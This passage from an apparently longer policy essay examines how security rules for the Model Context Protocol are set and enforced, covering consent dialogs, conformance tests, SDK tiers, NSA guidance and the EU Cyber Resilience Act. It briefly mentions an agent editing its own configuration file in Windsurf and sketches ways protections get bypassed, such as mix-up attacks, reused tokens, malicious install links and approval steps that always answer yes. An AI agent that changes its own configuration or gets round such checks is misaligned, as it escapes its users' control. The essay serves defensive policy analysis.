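A slow standards process also delays repairs. The IETF took over six years to standardise the issuer field, whereas MCP adopted Lauber's rule in about four months. MCP's maintainers had an easier task, because they could copy an answer that the IETF had already worked out. Even so, a fast process can be good for safety when the remedy is known. Speed also doesn't explain why MCP's first authorization rules lacked a mix-up defence, since comparing the draft with the IETF's current advice would have taken only days.

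Finally, developers don't wait for standards bodies to agree. MCP was already in wide use when the agentproto meeting failed to agree on a scope. A safer standard that arrives after developers have built on another protects few people unless it is so much better that they switch, or existing projects adopt parts of it. Partial adoption is more likely. MCP already takes its login rules from the IETF, and an MCP contributor submitted changes to agentproto's charter.

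Slower standards bodies therefore seem to produce better components more reliably than they produce safer systems. But two standards are too few to establish a rule, and people have spent many more years trying to break OAuth than MCP. A fairer test would compare more protocols from slower and faster standards bodies by counting the design flaws researchers found in each protocol's first five years, adjusted for how closely they had looked.

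### People with no part in the process

If an agent leaks a company's customer records through a badly designed tool, the affected customers never chose the agent or the protocol, and most have heard of neither. They have no obvious way to take part in the foundation, since companies pay to join it and its founding members included no consumer or privacy groups. They could join an IETF mailing list for free, but they would need to know it existed and understand the engineers' discussions, which companies can pay someone to follow for years.

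An MCP proposal must include its security implications, and every IETF standard must have a section on security. But the authors write these sections themselves, and they naturally think first about the parties to the connection. The victim of a mix-up attack is the client's user, whom the designers had in mind, but a person who is only mentioned in that user's mail is easier to overlook.

A few people at the agentproto meeting raised concerns about accountability and misuse. Naveed Ihsanullah argued that an audit is only worth building if it can identify who was responsible for an agent's actions, and pointed out that responsibility continues after login credentials expire. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would record who owns an agent for the purposes of legal liability, a question that interests the American Bar Association. Altanai Bisht objected to excluding behavioural security,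 and wanted the protocol to carry signals that would help applications detect misuse such as fake calls.

The IETF held a separate session on auditing agents in November 2026. Its agenda had three use cases of about five minutes each, one from the end user's point of view. A reliable record of what an agent did, and on whose authority, would help injured people more than a seat on a committee, because without that record they may be unable to show which company was at fault.

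Such records could also harm people. Flanagan gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A website that saw only the searches would learn that somebody wanted a flight, but a record that included the user's full instructions could reveal the medical condition and the job search to every company in the chain. The traveller's wish for privacy conflicts with the wish of someone harmed by an agent to trace each action to a person or company. Neither of them is likely to take part when engineers decide what the record contains.

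## How a safety requirement becomes binding

After engineers agree on a rule, someone still has to get developers to follow it. The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification lists principles on consent, privacy and tool safety, then states, as an earlier version did, that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This is true of some of the principles, but it is a poor reason to leave other protections optional.

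### What a protocol can and cannot check

The argument behind the sentence runs roughly as follows:

1. A protocol governs the messages between two systems.
2. Each system can check only what those messages, and the connection carrying them, reveal about the other.
3. Whether a message does harm depends on what each system does before sending it and after receiving it.
4. The protocol therefore cannot prevent the harm.

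This works for consent, since a `tools/call` message looks the same whether or not the host asked the user first. A field in the message confirming that the user agreed wouldn't help, because a careless host could fill it in every time without asking.

However, the conclusion does not hold in general. Many unsafe behaviours are visible from outside, so a standard can forbid them and a tester can detect them.

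| Requirement | How an outsider can check it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse requests without a login | Send one | Accounts with too much access |
| Accept only tokens issued for this server | Present a token issued for another server | Misuse of a valid token |
| Reject a tool description whose signature doesn't match | Alter a signed description | Harmful text that the owner signed |
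| Ask the user before running a new local server | The messages don't show it | – |

MCP makes login optional, requires the token check, and defines no signatures for tool descriptions. How binding a protection is therefore depends on more than how easy it is to verify.

A standard can also remove the message that makes an unsafe behaviour possible. Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol recommended that servers prompt the user only while handling a request from the client. The July 2026 version requires this and also changes the format. A server that needs an answer from the user now returns a reply marked as incomplete, and the client repeats its request with the answer attached. Servers no longer have a message for prompting a user when the client has not made a request, except with clients that still accept the older versions.

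The July version moved other work onto developers. SecurityWeek reports Akamai's view that developers and operators increasingly have to make security decisions the protocol used to enforce. For example, MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to remember a shopping cart gives the agent an ID for it, and the agent includes the ID in later calls. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of such an ID as proof of identity. A tester could check this by using one user's cart ID from another user's account. But each server's developer writes this code, so testing the SDKs would not reveal whether a server breaks the rule.

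### One rule, eight instruments

Some hosts let users install a local server with one click on a web page link, and the host then runs whatever command the link contains. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, July 2025) proposed that hosts must first show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user to approve it. Visual Studio Code and Cursor already did something similar. The proposal is now final.

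The rule can be written into a specification, a library, a contract or a statute, and each has different weaknesses.

| Instrument | Who enforces it | What it catches | How people evade or ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOULD | Nobody | Careful developers who hadn't thought of the problem | They decide they have a good reason not to comply |
| MUST | Nobody directly, though critics can point to a violation | Developers who want to claim conformance | They ask, but in a way that users click through |
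| SDK default | The SDK's maintainers, through its code | Developers who never consider the question | They write an approval step that always answers yes |
| Conformance test | The MCP project | Violations visible from outside | MCP's test suite cannot see a dialog |
| Registry admission | The registry's operator | Listed servers with suspicious commands | Attackers send links directly to users |
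| Host refusal | The host's maker | Servers known to be dangerous | The host is the program that should have asked |
| Procurement | Buyers | Products sold to organisations that check | Staff install free tools themselves |
| Law | Public authorities | Products sold in the territory | Sellers stay out of reach, or argue that a general duty doesn't require a dialog |

The rule is currently worded as a MUST, but little enforces it. It also covers one-click installation, so it does not clearly apply when an agent edits its own configuration file, as happened with Windsurf.

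An SDK has no user interface for requesting consent, but it could block unfamiliar launch commands unless the host supplied a function for asking the user. That would resemble the opt-in that OX Security proposed in its dispute with Anthropic over how MCP launches servers. Services that run without a user present would have to turn this check off. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) considers local, single-tenant and multi-tenant deployments separately, and a consent dialog makes most sense for local ones.

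Besides screening commands, a registry could limit its "install" buttons to hosts known to show users the command. Users of other hosts would have to copy the configuration by hand, which would at least put the command in front of them.

Making the rule more binding has limited value if most users approve the command anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people click a malicious installation link, 90% of them use hosts that show the dialog, and 20% of those who see it cancel. The rule would protect 180 people, or 200 if every host complied. If compliance stayed at 90% but a clearer dialog led 40% to cancel, it would protect 360. Delimarsky lists users who approve malicious commands despite the warning as a remaining risk. Running the server in a sandbox would limit the harm to those users, but MCP only recommends sandboxing and does not require it.

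### The conformance rule of 2026

MCP's maintainers write the specification in English, and the developers of ten official SDKs implement it in code. Their implementations don't always agree. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) counted 1,270 cases across the ten SDKs, an average of 127 each, in which an SDK had not implemented a clause of the specification. The researchers' tool marked 1,265 of these as exploitable, but a filter meant to separate dangerous omissions from harmless ones should probably remove more than five, so the total is the more useful figure.

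In 2026 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project adopted a rule intended to reduce this drift. *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs* requires the project's public test suite to cover any standards-track Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) that changes observable behaviour before the proposal can become final. A file must list every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal, each with either a test or a reason for not having one. The proposal's sponsor decides what counts as a requirement and checks that the list is complete. The new test must also pass on a reference implementation.

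The issuer check against mix-up attacks suits this kind of test well. A tester can pose as a malicious authorization server, return the wrong issuer, and fail any client that sends the authorization code anyway. In *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*, a talk from Anthropic, Carleton describes scenarios that simulate attacks and cover login flows.

The policy does not require a test for the consent rule. It covers only behaviour visible in messages, the connection or a local program's output, and it exempts requirements about what a client displays. A local server can detect that it has been launched, but not whether the host asked for consent first. The policy also does not apply retroactively to older proposals.

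Somebody could still test the rule outside MCP's suite by clicking an installation link whose command creates an empty file, pressing "cancel", and checking whether the file exists. A second test with a very long command would show whether the host displays all of it. This takes more work than checking messages, because every host has a different interface, but there are far fewer popular hosts than servers.

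The policy has two weaknesses even for behaviour it covers: a failed SHOULD produces only a warning, and, according to Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a change can become final before any official SDK has implemented it, provided that a reference implementation works. Passing the suite also doesn't prove that an SDK follows the whole specification. *MCPGuard*, a November 2026 study that shares its name with the paper on tool names, compares the specification with the code of the Python and TypeScript SDKs, then runs an experiment to confirm each suspected gap. This method can reveal omissions that no test covers.

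### What an SDK's tier shows

The project uses the test results to sort its official SDKs into three tiers. Harper and Weinberger (2025) proposed the system in *SDKs Tiering System* because users could not tell which features each library supported or how quickly maintainers would fix security problems. The requirements below come from Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, and the tier assignments, as of August 2026, come from its *SDKs*.

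| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| Support for new features | Before the new version's release | Within six months | No commitment |
| Critical bugs fixed | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | No requirement |
| SDKs | TypeScript, Python, C#, Go, Rust | Java, Ruby | Swift, PHP, Kotlin |

Critical bugs include vulnerabilities that score at least 7 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. The deadline for fixing them may protect users more than the pass rate does, but each product's developer still has to install the fix.

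The pass rate excludes disputed tests, pending tests and tests of experimental features, and it weights the rest equally. A Tier 2 SDK may fail a fifth of the counted tests, and the percentage does not show whether the failures involve text formatting or stolen tokens. A separate score for security tests would be more informative. The tier also depends on more than the pass rate, since the Model Context Protocol blog reported a 100% pass rate for the Ruby SDK while it was still in Tier 2.

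An SDK can lose its tier if its latest stable release fails tests continuously for four weeks. The penalty is a lower label, and developers can still use the SDK. The penalty would matter more if large buyers refused products built on lower-tier SDKs, or if hosts refused to connect to them.

### How browsers police certificate issuers

Website security has a similar division of labour, but breaking the rules carries a real penalty. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser checks the site's identity using a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. Each browser maker keeps a list of authorities it trusts, and its browser shows a full-page warning if a site's certificate comes from any other. An industry body of browser makers and certificate authorities agrees on the rules, but the browser makers enforce them by removing authorities from their lists.

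Entrust, a long-established certificate authority, lost the trust of major browsers after a series of rule violations. In March 2024 it disclosed that more than 26,000 of its certificates lacked a link that the rules required. The mistake was minor and no attacker had exploited it. But Entrust at first kept issuing the faulty certificates and did not revoke them within the five days the rules allowed. In June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that November, citing several years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple followed. Entrust sold its public certificate business the next year.

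The sanction worked without a court or regulator because a certificate that Chrome rejects is nearly useless to a website. It disrupted others fairly little, since existing certificates kept working until they expired and websites could buy new ones from another authority. Public logs of issued certificates let outsiders find mistakes that an authority had missed or kept quiet about.

The makers of popular hosts could treat MCP servers the same way. They could publish a test of whether servers reject tokens issued for other services, and set a date after which their hosts refuse servers that fail. This would be harder than policing certificates, because there are thousands of servers, many have no close substitute, and no public log records how they behave.

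The comparison with browsers does not apply to the consent rule for local servers, because browser makers enforce rules on others, while this rule binds the hosts themselves. Someone with power over hosts would have to enforce it, such as operating system makers, the AI companies whose models the hosts use, or employers.

Private enforcers can also have their own interests. Google runs a certificate authority, so its decision removed a competitor. Mozilla and Apple reached the same conclusion, which is some evidence that the decision was fair.

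### The NSA's guidance and what buyers can demand

The most prominent official advice on MCP is the NSA's guidance of May 2026. It treats the specification's remark about enforcement as part of the problem and lists several things the protocol lacks:

- MCP has no way for two systems to exchange role-based permissions, such as "may read but not delete", when they connect.
- Once a user has approved a server, its capabilities can often change without a new approval.
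- MCP does not require tokens to expire or specify how to revoke them.
- Implementers decide what to log, so many log very little.
- MCP has no means of isolating one task's data from another's.

Some of the guidance has already aged, such as its warnings about hijacked sessions, which apply only to versions before July 2026.

An organisation can follow many of the NSA's recommendations on its own. It can run tools in a sandbox, filter outgoing traffic, keep an inventory of servers, record every tool call, and scan its network for unapproved servers. It can also separate tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that a weather tool never runs alongside health records. But the NSA also wants each message to contain a signature and an expiry time, so that attackers cannot replay old messages. This requirement belongs in the standard because both sides would need to agree on the format, so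 a company cannot adopt it alone for servers that other people run.

The guidance is advisory and sets no deadline or penalty. Its purpose statement cites the NSA's responsibility for national security systems, the US military and defence contractors, but it does not require even them to comply. NSA (2026) only encourages organisations to adopt a broader guide to agents, which the NSA issued with Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. NIST's guidelines are also voluntary.

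Advice can become binding when a buyer writes it into a contract. A defence ministry could require every supplier's assistant to open a dialog showing the full command before running a new local server. The ministry could test this before paying, and cancel the contract if an update removed the dialog. Suppliers would probably ship the same dialog to their other customers, because maintaining two versions costs more.

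Buyers have little ready-made evidence to ask for. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) describes plans to test whether MCP's login features keep their security properties when companies combine products from different vendors. The first official MCP certification, from the Agentic AI Foundation, tests people's knowledge of the protocol and does not certify products.

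Procurement requirements also don't cover software that nobody bought. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, developers at most of the large companies it spoke to had connected a dozen servers to their coding agents before the teams responsible for company systems could ask about them. Employers have some control over this because, as TechInformed notes, organisations can switch MCP on or off for their GitHub Copilot users. But a complete ban may push staff towards tools that the company cannot see.

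### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for nearly all software and connected devices sold in the EU. It mentions neither MCP nor consent dialogs. A manufacturer must assess its product's risks, ship the product with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. National authorities can order a manufacturer to fix or withdraw a product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

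The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Under the regulation's dates, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. If a product is already on sale by then, the main security requirements apply only if the manufacturer substantially changes it, but the reporting duty applies either way.

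A company that sells a desktop assistant in the EU would count as a manufacturer under the Act. If the assistant ran commands from web links without asking the user, an authority could argue that its default settings were not secure. The company might answer that a sandbox made a confirmation dialog unnecessary, and it could be right, because the Act requires an outcome but does not prescribe a mechanism. This approach avoids South Korea's mistake of writing one technology into its rules, but it leaves developers less certain what will satisfy an inspector. European standards bodies are writing detailed standards to reduce that uncertainty, and a product that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply.

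The Act treats open-source software more leniently. A volunteer who publishes a weather server and makes no money from it has no duties. A foundation or company that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use, without selling it as a manufacturer, is an "open-source software steward". Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, handle vulnerabilities properly, cooperate with authorities and report some exploited vulnerabilities and incidents, but they cannot be fined. The Linux Foundation would probably be a steward for MCP's official SDKs. The MCP specification is a document, so the Act does not treat it as a product.

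The Act still puts indirect pressure on the SDKs' maintainers. A manufacturer that uses someone else's component in a product must check that the component does not compromise the product's security and report any vulnerability it finds to the component's maintainer. Manufacturers that use an MCP SDK will therefore want evidence that it is sound, and its tier and test results are an obvious place to look.

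Remote servers are a larger gap. The Act covers online services that a product needs in order to work and for which its manufacturer is responsible. An independent online service, such as a hosted weather server that any agent can call, would usually fall outside the Act, though other EU laws may apply.

### Do strict rules backfire?

Opponents of stricter rules argue that these rules slow adoption, favour large companies and drive developers to looser protocols. All three can happen, but the likelihood of each depends on the rule.

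The consent dialog should slow adoption very little. It changes none of MCP's messages, existing servers keep working, and two leading editors had dialogs before the rule required them. Requiring authorization servers to send their issuer would slow adoption more, because clients would lose access to every service that had not yet been updated. The maintainers' plan to tighten that rule later gives developers time to prepare. A delay can also benefit customers, for example when a company waits to connect an agent to their records until the server checks tokens properly.

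The objection about large companies is stronger. A €50,000 security audit costs 5% of revenue for a firm that brings in €1 million, and 0.005% for one that brings in €1 billion. Large companies may even support rules that they already meet and that their smaller rivals cannot afford to. The best answer is to build as much of the work as possible into free SDKs and tests, so that each firm doesn't have to repeat it. If an SDK checks tokens by default, a developer working alone gets the same protection as Google. The Cyber Resilience Act makes smaller concessions, such as not fining small firms that miss the 24-hour deadline.

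Developers are unlikely to abandon MCP over a consent dialog, since they would lose access to thousands of servers. They are more likely to stay with MCP and work around a rule. Some did this by building proxies with a shared client ID when few authorization servers supported the recommended form of registration. A strict rule is therefore most dangerous when existing software cannot comply with it, so maintainers should check whether it can before they change a SHOULD to a MUST.

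Stanley argues in *MCP security isn't inevitable* that standards reduce risk when they standardise security and its enforcement as well as the interface. If only one protocol does this, a rival could attract developers by requiring less of them. The Cyber Resilience Act makes this harder because a manufacturer has the same duties whichever protocol its product uses.
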